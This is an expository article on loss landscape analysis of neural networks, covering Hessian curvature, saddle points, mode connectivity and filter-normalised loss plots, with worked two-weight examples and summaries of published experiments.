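# Loss landscape analysis: what the shape of the training loss explains about generalisation and trainability in deep networks

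## What a loss landscape is and what it is asked to explain

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss as a function of all its weights, for a fixed set of training data. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on that data. For a network with two weights, the landscape is a surface whose height is the loss. Networks in practical use have millions or billions of weights, so researchers study slices of the landscape, measure its slope and curvature, and analyse small models that they can solve by hand. Since the 1990s they have used these methods to try to explain why trained networks do well on new data and why some networks are hard to train.

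### Training as movement on the landscape

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming from the layer below and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the multipliers in these sums together with the constants added to them. (Many authors call the constants "biases" and the whole collection "parameters".)

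Three network designs recur in the experiments. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so it responds to an edge or a texture wherever one occurs. A residual network has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. A transformer, the design behind current language models, uses attention, which combines information from different positions in a text.

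Write $w$ for the list of all weights and $f(w,x)$ for the network's output on an input $x$. With $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, the training loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(w,x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for the mismatch between output and answer. It may be the squared difference. For classification it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class.

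Gradient descent lowers this number step by step. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of slopes, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase, so each update moves the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. If it is too small, training is slow; if it is too large, the step overshoots and the loss may grow. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through every training example, which takes a lot of computation, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each update on the average gradient over a small random sample of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in that sample. Larger batches give less noisy estimates of the gradient but require more computation. Textbooks sometimes use the name SGD only for a batch size of one, but experimental papers generally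 use it for any batch size.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that gradient descent is usually discouraged in classical numerical optimisation because it can converge slowly, is sensitive to the step size and starting point, and easily gets stuck. These faults are tolerable in deep learning because a rough solution is often good enough, and because first derivatives take little computation compared with the second derivatives that better methods need.

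The training loss doesn't measure how a network performs on new data, so researchers hold back a test set and evaluate the trained network on it. The test error is the share of test examples that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the error (or loss) on new data and on the training data. A network with 1% training error and 6% test error has a gap of five percentage points. One with 40% training error and 41% test error has a gap of only one point but is a far worse classifier, so a paper that reports only the gap doesn't show how accurate the network is.

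### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

Most landscape measurements describe a small neighbourhood of one point. The standard tool is the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small change $d$ to the weights:

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top} d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d.$$

The middle term is the slope and the last is the curvature. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix whose $(i, j)$ entry is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights $i$ and $j$. The approximation error shrinks faster than the square of the size of $d$, so the formula is reliable close to $w$ but may be inaccurate farther away.

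Because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Along each eigenvector $v$, the Hessian simply multiplies by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, so $Hv = \lambda v$. For a step of length $t$ in that direction, the curvature term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$. At a point where the slope is zero, the loss therefore rises on both sides if the eigenvalue is positive, as in a valley, and falls on both sides if it is negative, as on a ridge. If the eigenvalue is zero, second derivatives alone don't determine whether the loss stays level or bends very gently up or down. Grosse's lecture notes, *Taylor Approximations*, give the example of the one-weight function $-w^4$, whose second derivative at zero is zero even though the point is a maximum.

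A point where the slope is zero is a local minimum if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. It is a saddle point if some eigenvalues are positive and some are negative, which means the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

The Hessian of a large network has as many eigenvalues as the network has weights, so papers report summaries. The top (largest) eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. At a minimum, adding independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the loss on average by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the trace. The two summaries can give different impressions of how sharp a minimum is, since it may curve steeply in one direction and be nearly flat in all the others. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) restricts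 the trace to cases where the Hessian is positive definite (all eigenvalues positive). The restriction matters because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum at a saddle point, so a strongly curved landscape can have a trace near zero.

"Sharpness" is a loose term for measures of how fast the loss rises around a point, such as the top eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and quickly around a sharp one.

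### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so it computes $f(x) = abx$. Give it a single training example, input 1 with correct answer 1, and half the squared error as its loss:

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) work through this case in an appendix to *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*. The loss is zero exactly when $ab = 1$, so the minima form a hyperbola with two branches. Every point on it gives the same function, $f(x) = x$.

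Differentiating twice gives a Hessian with $b^2$ and $a^2$ on the diagonal and $2ab-1$ in the other two places. On the curve $ab=1$ this becomes

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $a^2b^2 - 1 = 0$, so one eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the other is $a^2+b^2$.

At the point $(1,1)$ the top eigenvalue is 2, and its direction is the diagonal along which both weights grow together. A step of length 0.1 in that direction should raise the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot 0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the actual increase is 0.0107. The other eigenvalue is 0, and its direction is the diagonal along which $a$ grows while $b$ shrinks. A step of the same length there raises the loss by only 0.0000125, less than 1/800 as much. The loss still rises slightly because the step is straight and the valley floor curves away from it.

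Even this flatness can disappear away from the minima. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a circular valley. On the valley floor, the loss has no second-order curvature in the direction tangent to the circle. Higher up the outer wall, a straight step in the tangent direction also moves slightly outwards, up the slope, so the loss curves upwards along the step.

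The flat direction in the two-weight network comes from a rescaling symmetry. Multiply $a$ by any nonzero number $c$ and divide $b$ by $c$, and the product $ab$, and with it every output, stays the same. Where training ends up along the valley depends on where it starts. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ at the same rate, so the difference $Q = a^2 - b^2$ never moves. With steps of ordinary size it moves a little: from $(1.5,\,0.5)$, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ cuts the loss from 0.031 to 0.017 and changes $Q$ from 2 to 1.999. Combining $Q$ with $ab=1$ gives a top eigenvalue of $\sqrt{Q^2+4}$ at the end of training, which is smallest when the two weights start out equal in size. (Zhao and colleagues print this eigenvalue with an extra factor of 2. That looks like a slip, since the matrix they give just above it has trace $\sqrt{Q^2+4}$.)

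Larger networks have many such directions. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues trained a linear network with 750 weights, arranged in two matrices, and found that 700 of the 750 Hessian eigenvalues were zero to within 0.001. This is the expected number, because the loss depends on the weights only through the product of the two matrices, which has 50 entries, leaving 700 directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss.

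Nonlinear networks keep part of this freedom. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so one can multiply all the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number $c$ and divide all the weights leaving it by $c$ without changing the network's output. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this symmetry along with related ones in normalisation layers and transformer attention layers.

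These symmetries complicate any measurement of curvature. In the two-weight network, the top eigenvalue, $a^2+b^2$, varies along the valley although the function stays the same. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network has learned.

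### Adam as a change of axes

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, while Adam gives each weight its own. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients have been large and enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients have been small. According to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, modern large models are typically trained using Adam with weight decay (a slight shrinking of all weights at each step).

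Leave aside the averaging of the gradient itself, and collect the divisors in a diagonal matrix $P$, so that the update is $w \leftarrow w - \eta P^{-1}\nabla L(w)$. Now measure the weights in new units, $u = P^{1/2}w$. In these units the update is ordinary gradient descent, on a landscape stretched along some axes and squeezed along others. The Hessian of that landscape is

$$P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2},$$

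the preconditioned Hessian. Take the two-weight network at $(1,1)$ and suppose that the divisor is 4 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The preconditioned Hessian then has eigenvalues 0 and 1.25, where the ordinary one has 0 and 2. The network and its loss are the same in both cases; only the units differ. In real training $P$ also changes from step to step, so the axes keep shifting while the optimiser moves.

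### Two questions with separate answers

The generalisation question asks why weights that fit the training data also work on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that networks have enough weights to fit any dataset, including one with random labels. A low training loss therefore cannot fully explain a low test error. Researchers who study the landscape look for the rest of the explanation in the shape of the loss around the solution. Their best-known hypothesis is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed, with flatter solutions doing better in some settings and worse in others.

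The trainability question is why some networks never reach a low training loss, or reach it only with a careful choice of starting point and learning rate. The relevant features of the landscape are those along the path that training takes: gradients that vanish or explode as the network gets deeper, saddle points, and steep curvature, which limits how large a learning rate gradient descent can use. Bandeira and colleagues' textbook lists vanishing and exploding gradients and overfitting as separate difficulties with different remedies. Careful initialisation, batch normalisation and gradient clipping help with the gradients, while penalties on large weights, early stopping and extra data made by altering existing examples help against overfitting.

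Explaining why a network trains does not necessarily explain why it generalises, or vice versa. A network that fits random labels has trained successfully, but its test error is no better than guessing. In the two-weight network, moving along the valley changes the top eigenvalue, and therefore the largest learning rate at which training is stable there, but it cannot change the test error because the network still computes the same function.

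The underlying reason is that the landscape does not depend on test data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. On the landscape defined by the 1% sample, all three solutions appear as minima, although the networks trained on more data classify new digits better. On the landscape defined by the full dataset, only the network trained on all the images is still at a minimum.

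In practice the two questions affect each other. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, go as far as to call optimisation and generalisation inseparable in practice, since the noise in SGD influences both how training explores the landscape and where it settles. Batch size and learning rate may well determine which of many equally good fits a network ends up with. Finding out whether that choice improves the test error requires test data.

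## Local minima, saddle points and paths between solutions

For decades, the standard worry about neural networks was that gradient descent, which only moves downhill, could stop at a local minimum whose loss is far above the best available. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably, which helped push the field towards methods with convex losses, where bad local minima cannot occur. Researchers who later trained larger networks noticed that runs from different random starting weights ended with very similar performance. If training often stopped at bad minima, some of those runs should have performed much worse than others.

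### Why saddle points outnumber minima

A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a minimum only if all its Hessian eigenvalues are positive (degenerate cases aside). If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, one critical point in 1,024 would be a minimum with 10 weights, and about one in 10³⁰ with 100 weights.

The coin-flip picture is crude because a matrix's eigenvalues are not independent and because it ignores the height of the critical point. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) use a sharper result from Bray and Dean for random Gaussian functions, a standard model of rugged surfaces. The eigenvalues at a critical point of such a function follow a semicircular distribution, whose centre depends on the point's height. At lower points the semicircle is shifted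 towards positive values, and near the global minimum every eigenvalue is positive. On such a surface, high critical points are therefore almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima are close in height to the global minimum.

Gradient descent usually escapes a saddle, but the escape can be slow. The two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has a saddle at the origin, with loss ½ and eigenvalues 1 and −1. A small displacement from the origin along the diagonal $a=b$ grows by a factor of about $1+\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$, it takes about 49 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. If the negative eigenvalue were −0.01, the same growth would take about 4,600 steps. On a plot of loss against time, that delay would look like a local minimum.

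Dauphin and colleagues tested whether real networks follow Bray and Dean's pattern. To find critical points of every kind, they used Newton's method, which divides the step along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. Near a saddle, this reverses the step in the downhill directions, so the method moves towards the saddle. They trained small networks on MNIST, with its images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from slightly perturbed points along training runs and half from random weights. The error at the critical points they found rose with the share of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicts. However, the distribution of eigenvalues was not a semicircle, and many eigenvalues were zero.

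They also built an optimiser that divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue, which keeps the long steps of Newton's method but moves away from saddles. On a network with seven hidden layers, trained to reproduce its own input, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Continuing with the new optimiser reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. Further progress was evidently possible from where SGD stalled, but this doesn't establish that a saddle caused the stall, because an optimiser that takes long steps would also cross a flat slope quickly.

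### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive this picture from the structure of a network. A ReLU network's output is a sum over all routes from an input to the output. Each route contributes the input times the product of the weights along it, provided that every ReLU on the route is switched on. With several simplifying assumptions, the loss of a network with $H$ layers of weights becomes, up to constants,

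$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_i w_i^2=1,$$

where the $X$ are independent standard normal numbers and $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the network. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Earlier theorems about it give a threshold at $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. For large $\Lambda$, a critical point above the threshold is almost certainly a saddle with many downhill directions. The local minima lie in a band between the threshold and the global minimum.

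The assumptions are severe. In a real network one pixel feeds many routes, while the model gives every route its own independent input. Routes in the model are active at random, regardless of the input, whereas in a ReLU network the input determines which routes are active. The formula also doesn't depend on the correct labels, so networks trained on true labels and on random labels would have statistically identical landscapes. Choromanska and colleagues themselves call the assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Huang and Deng write that the independence and redundancy assumptions remain unverified for practical networks. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent theoretical work no longer derives networks from spin glasses and instead studies spin-glass-like functions as toy landscapes.

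The accompanying experiment is informative even without the theory. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer on shrunken MNIST images. As the layer grew from 25 to 500 units, the test losses became more similar, even after rescaling, and poor results became rare. Over the same range, the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41, so finding the lowest minimum of a large network's training loss would do little to improve its performance on new data.

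### Searches that stop at the wrong points

The measured link between error and negative curvature depends on having found real critical points. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) argue that the searches often failed to find them. One common search minimises half the squared length of the gradient, $\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2$. The gradient of that quantity is $H\nabla L$, where $H$ is the Hessian. It is zero at critical points, but also wherever the Hessian maps a nonzero gradient to zero, so the search can stall at points that aren't critical. Newton's method stalls at the same points, which Frye and colleagues call gradient-flat.

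The problem appears even in a one-variable slice of their example, the function $\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$, whose only critical point is at $x=-3$. At $x=\sqrt2$ the second derivative is zero and the slope, about 3.3, is lower than at any nearby point. A search for critical points that starts near $x=\sqrt2$ can settle there even though the slope is not zero. Neural networks are prone to this failure because so many of their Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero.

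Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for critical points on a small network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce 4 × 4 MNIST images. Of these searches, 14% ended at likely critical points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. When they plotted loss against the share of negative eigenvalues for the most gradient-flat points of each search, they recovered the curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The likely critical points did not lie on that curve, and their loss equalled that of a network with all weights set to zero.

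This removes much of the experimental support for the saddle-point picture but does not show that it is false. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so readers cannot tell from their paper which kind of point they found. The networks in both studies were also tiny.

*On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves that, for certain networks, the cross-entropy loss has no closed basin whose lowest loss is high. These networks have smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and at least as many hidden neurons connected directly to the output as there are training examples. For almost every setting of the hidden weights, those neurons respond differently enough to the examples that some choice of output weights fits all the labels. Cross-entropy is convex in the output weights, so moving them in a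 straight line towards that choice never raises the loss above its starting value.

The condition is demanding because 50,000 training images require 50,000 such neurons, which Nguyen and colleagues supply by adding connections from earlier layers. The theorem guarantees that a downward path exists, but not that gradient descent follows it. Fixing random hidden weights and solving for the output weights reaches zero training error directly, but in their experiments it generalised significantly worse than SGD.

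### The straight line from start to finish

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, introduced a much cheaper test. Take the initial weights $w_0$ and the trained weights $w_1$, and compute the loss at

$$w(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,w_0+\alpha\,w_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

"Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems" measured the training loss along a straight line from the initial parameters to the trained ones for seven kinds of model. The loss fell smoothly in most cases, with a low barrier near the start for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The paper concluded that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

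The two-weight network they also analysed suggests some caution in interpreting such plots. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on the line from the origin to the solution $(1,1)$, the loss is $\tfrac12(\alpha^2-1)^2$, which falls continuously from ½ to 0. The line starts at a saddle point, where gradient descent would not move, but this appears on the plot only as a flat stretch at the start.

Larger networks don't show the smooth slope. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test with residual networks and VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections. On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a far larger image dataset, the loss didn't drop until the very end. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation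 in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, could produce bumps in the loss by using Adam, large learning rates or batch normalisation (which standardises each unit's values across a batch). Among their small image classifiers with batch normalisation, none trained by SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 or below had a bump, while every one trained by Adam at 0.03 or above did. All of these networks reached a training loss below 0.1, so the bumps didn't stop them from training.

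Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the training of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 one element at a time. The shape of the line and the test accuracy moved independently:

| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from weights trained on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Better |
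| Use less training data | Falls steadily | Worse |
| Increase weight decay | Plateau, then a drop | Worse |
| Use a deeper network | Higher barriers in individual blocks | Better |

In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle took runs whose line crossed a barrier and restarted training from the weights at the top of it. The new runs trained faster and reached higher test accuracy than the originals. A barrier on the line is evidently a poor guide to where training will be difficult, since SGD doesn't follow the line. Vlaar and Frankle mostly measure test accuracy, so their table is evidence about generalisation. Better evidence about trainability comes from Lucas and colleagues, whose networks fitted the training data regardless of barriers.

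### Curved paths between solutions

A line between two separately trained networks nearly always crosses a barrier, which makes the solutions look like isolated pits. Two groups showed independently in 2018 that the pits are connected. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a path made of two straight segments that meet at a bend $\theta$. They trained the bend as if it were a network:

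1. Train two networks from different random starts, and keep their weights fixed as the endpoints.
2. Place the bend halfway between them.
3. Pick a random point on the path, compute the loss of the network with those weights, and move the bend a small step to lower it.
4. Repeat until the average loss along the path stops falling.

On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For two types of residual network, it peaked at 80% and 66%. Along the trained paths, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. Points on a path also make different predictions, so they aren't merely rescaled copies of one network. For a 164-layer residual network, averaging the outputs of one endpoint and a point 40% of the way along the path worked as well as averaging those of the two endpoints.

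Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to look for paths between solutions. They placed a chain of weight settings between two solutions, moved each setting at right angles to the chain to reduce its loss, and added settings wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. With ten solutions per architecture, they found paths along which the training loss stayed essentially flat and the test error rose slightly.

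The two-weight network suggests why network size affects the barriers between solutions. Its solutions form two branches, one through $(1,1)$ and one through $(-1,-1)$, and any path between them must cross $ab=0$, where the loss is ½. With a second hidden unit, the network computes $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$. If that unit's weights are zero at both endpoints, the straight line between them still reaches a loss of ½. A bend at $a_1=b_1=0$, $a_2=b_2\approx1.22$, which gives the lowest average loss, reduces the peak to 0.125. The loss stays at exactly zero along the smooth curve $a_1=b_1=\cos\phi$, $a_2=b_2=\sin\phi$, with $\phi$ going from 0 to $\pi$, because the second unit makes up the rest of the output while the first unit's weights change sign. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which high barriers between solutions of a network with three hidden neurons disappeared as neurons were added.

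Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that many independently trained large networks are joined by multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not just by single paths.

### When the straight line works

Some pairs of solutions can be joined by a straight line without crossing a loss barrier. Frankle's interpolation study hints at this. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the line from the current weights to the final ones crossed a barrier from about iteration 16 of 62,560, but not after iteration 2,000. Early training seems to fix the region in which the network ends up.

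In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained one network briefly, copied it, and trained the copies on differently ordered data. With enough shared training, there is no loss barrier on the straight line between the two trained copies. Sharing only the random starting weights is often not enough. Vlaar and Frankle report a transfer-learning study by Neyshabur and colleagues in which two 50-layer residual networks had no barrier between them when both started from pre-trained weights, but had one when both started from the same random weights.

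When two networks share no training history, part of the barrier between them comes from how their neurons are numbered. In the network with two hidden units, the settings $(a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2)=(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ are the same network with its units swapped, yet the loss halfway between them is 0.125. Renumbering the units of one removes the barrier, because the two settings then coincide. Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most barriers between SGD solutions would vanish after the right renumbering. Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave algorithms that reorder one network's neurons, layer by layer, to match the other's weights as closely as possible. These algorithms removed the barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, provided that the networks were wide enough.

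### Slow regions in large models

Isolated basins with a high minimum loss are no longer a good explanation of failed training in large networks. Huang and Deng cite a further theorem by Nguyen that, for sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the set of all weights with a loss below any given level is connected. This means that from any starting point, a path leads towards the lowest loss without rising above the starting loss. Bad local minima can still exist, particularly in small networks, and Frye and colleagues found one in a network they trained on 50 randomly labelled images.

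Flat regions of the loss landscape may still explain why training can be slow, and recent work on language models supports this. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model to run with weights rounded to a few bits and becomes very slow below four bits. In a LLaMA-3 model with about a billion weights, rounded to three bits, the share of Hessian eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. The rest were a balanced mix of positive and negative. At one bit, 63% were near zero, and the largest were below 1 in magnitude, compared with about 6 at three bits. Li and colleagues conclude that the weights linger around saddle points. They made training up to four times faster by adding noise to the weights and periodically moving them part of the way towards their rounded values.

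Frye's objection applies here too. A small gradient and eigenvalues of both signs show that the region is flat and curves upward in some directions and downward in others, but not that there is a critical point nearby. The gradients are also approximate, because rounding has no useful derivative and the method passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged. The speed-up is good evidence that flatness was slowing the training, whether or not a saddle was the cause. It is less clear how far this applies to training at ordinary precision, since the flattening was strongest where the rounding was coarsest.

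## Plots of deep networks with and without skip connections

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss over a plane around a single trained solution, which shows two directions at once where a straight line shows only one. Their two surfaces for a 56-layer network are the best-known pictures in the field. Without skip connections the surface looks jagged, and with them it looks like a smooth bowl. The plots seem to explain why very deep networks without skip connections (plain networks) are hard to train.

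### Drawing the plots

1. Train a network and take its final weights $w^*$ as the centre of the plot.
2. Draw two random directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, each with one normally distributed number per weight. The weights of the batch-normalisation layers stay fixed.
3. Rescale each direction filter by filter. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one unit of an ordinary layer. If $d_{ij}$ is the part of a direction that belongs to filter $j$ of layer $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the filter itself, replace
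$$d_{ij}\leftarrow\frac{d_{ij}}{\|d_{ij}\|}\,\|w_{ij}\|.$$
4. Compute the training loss $L(w^*+\alpha\delta+\beta\eta)$ on a grid of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The usual grid has 51 × 51 points, and computing the loss at each point requires a pass through the training set. Computing the whole grid for a 56-layer residual network took about an hour on four GPUs.

The third step, filter normalisation, was new, and an experiment with a nine-layer VGG network shows why it was needed. Li and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 128 and 8,192, for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data), and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch one sharp, but with weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The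 small batch gave the lower test error in both cases.

The reversal came from the size of the weights. A batch size of 128 means 64 times as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 8,192. Without weight decay, the weights grow throughout training, so the small-batch run ended with larger weights than the large-batch run. With weight decay, every update also shrinks the weights, so the small-batch run ended with the smaller weights. A step of fixed length changes small weights by a larger proportion, so the loss rises faster. Because batch normalisation makes the overall size of these weights irrelevant to the network's output, the difference between the plots reflected the scale of the weights.

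The two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows how the normalisation helps. Its solutions at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are equivalent, but the average curvature along unnormalised random directions, which equals the trace of the Hessian, is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Each filter is a single weight, so a normalised direction is $(\pm a,\pm b)$. Everywhere along the valley $ab=1$, the curvature in such a direction is 4 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. In larger networks the normalisation cancels the rescaling of whole layers, but not always of single hidden units, because a unit's outgoing weights make up only part of each filter in the next layer.

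With filter normalisation, the differences between the VGG solutions became much smaller. The large-batch solutions still looked somewhat sharper, in line with their higher test error. In a similar comparison on a 56-layer residual network trained with SGD and weight decay, the test error was 5.89% at batch size 128 and 10.59% at 4,096. Li and colleagues conclude that sharpness in normalised plots correlates well with test error, but they judged sharpness by eye from a modest number of plots.

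### Depth, skip connections and width

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues removed the skip connections from residual networks of three depths but kept the batch normalisation. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs.

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, skip connections | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| 20 layers, plain | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% |
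| 56 layers, skip connections | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% |
| 110 layers, skip connections | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| 110 layers, plain | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% |

At 20 layers, the plots with and without skip connections look much alike. At 56 layers, the plot of the plain network, which has no skip connections, has large regions where the downhill direction doesn't point towards the solution at the centre. At 110 layers, the plain network's loss climbs steeply in every direction shown. With skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 has almost the same shape and width at 20 layers as at 110.

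Width had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer networks two, four or eight times as many filters per layer, the chaotic regions shrank and then disappeared, even without skip connections. Adding skip connections widened the minima further.

SGD could not train a plain network of 156 layers, even at very low learning rates. Li and colleagues suggest that it failed because of where training started. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10\approx2.3$, and standard random initialisation gives a loss below 2.5. In the smooth plots, the bowl around the solution extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the plots of deep plain networks, the bowl ends at a lower loss, so training would start outside it, among slopes that give little information about where the solution lies. The University of Maryland's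 project page, *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018), attributes "a dramatic 'convexification'" of the landscape to skip connections.

The plots don't depend much on which random directions are chosen. Ten different directions gave nearly the same curve for the nine-layer VGG network. Repeated plots of the 56-layer plain network varied in detail but were all chaotic.

### What a random slice hides

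Agreement between random slices doesn't show that they capture the whole landscape, because they can all miss the same thing. Let the Hessian have eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with eigenvectors $v_i$. Along a direction $d$ of length one, the curvature is

$$d^\top H d=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top d)^2.$$

The factors $(v_i^\top d)^2$ are never negative and add up to one, so the curvature along $d$ is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. For a random direction among $N$ weights, each factor is $1/N$ on average, and the expected curvature is the mean eigenvalue. Ten eigenvalues of 100 among a million zeros therefore give an expected curvature of about 0.001. Adding one eigenvalue of −50, which means that the loss curves downwards along its eigenvector, lowers the mean only to 0.00095. The loss along a random line through that point has about one chance in 800 of curving downwards.

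Non-convexity visible in a plot is therefore real, because a weighted average of the eigenvalues can be negative only if some eigenvalue is negative. Apparent convexity is weak evidence that the loss is convex, because it only means that positive curvature dominates the average. Li and colleagues make both points. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, object to Li and colleagues' statement that the largest and smallest curvatures within a two-dimensional plot are also weighted averages of the eigenvalues. The objection seems to be about the weights. The most and least curved directions within the plane depend on the Hessian, so the weights no longer follow the simple random distribution that Li and colleagues describe, but they are still non-negative.

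Böttcher and Wheeler also measured how often random planes reveal a saddle. One of their test functions curves upwards in 1,000 directions and equally strongly downwards in 800. (Their text implies 900 downward directions, but the function's formula gives 800.) Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed curvature of both signs.

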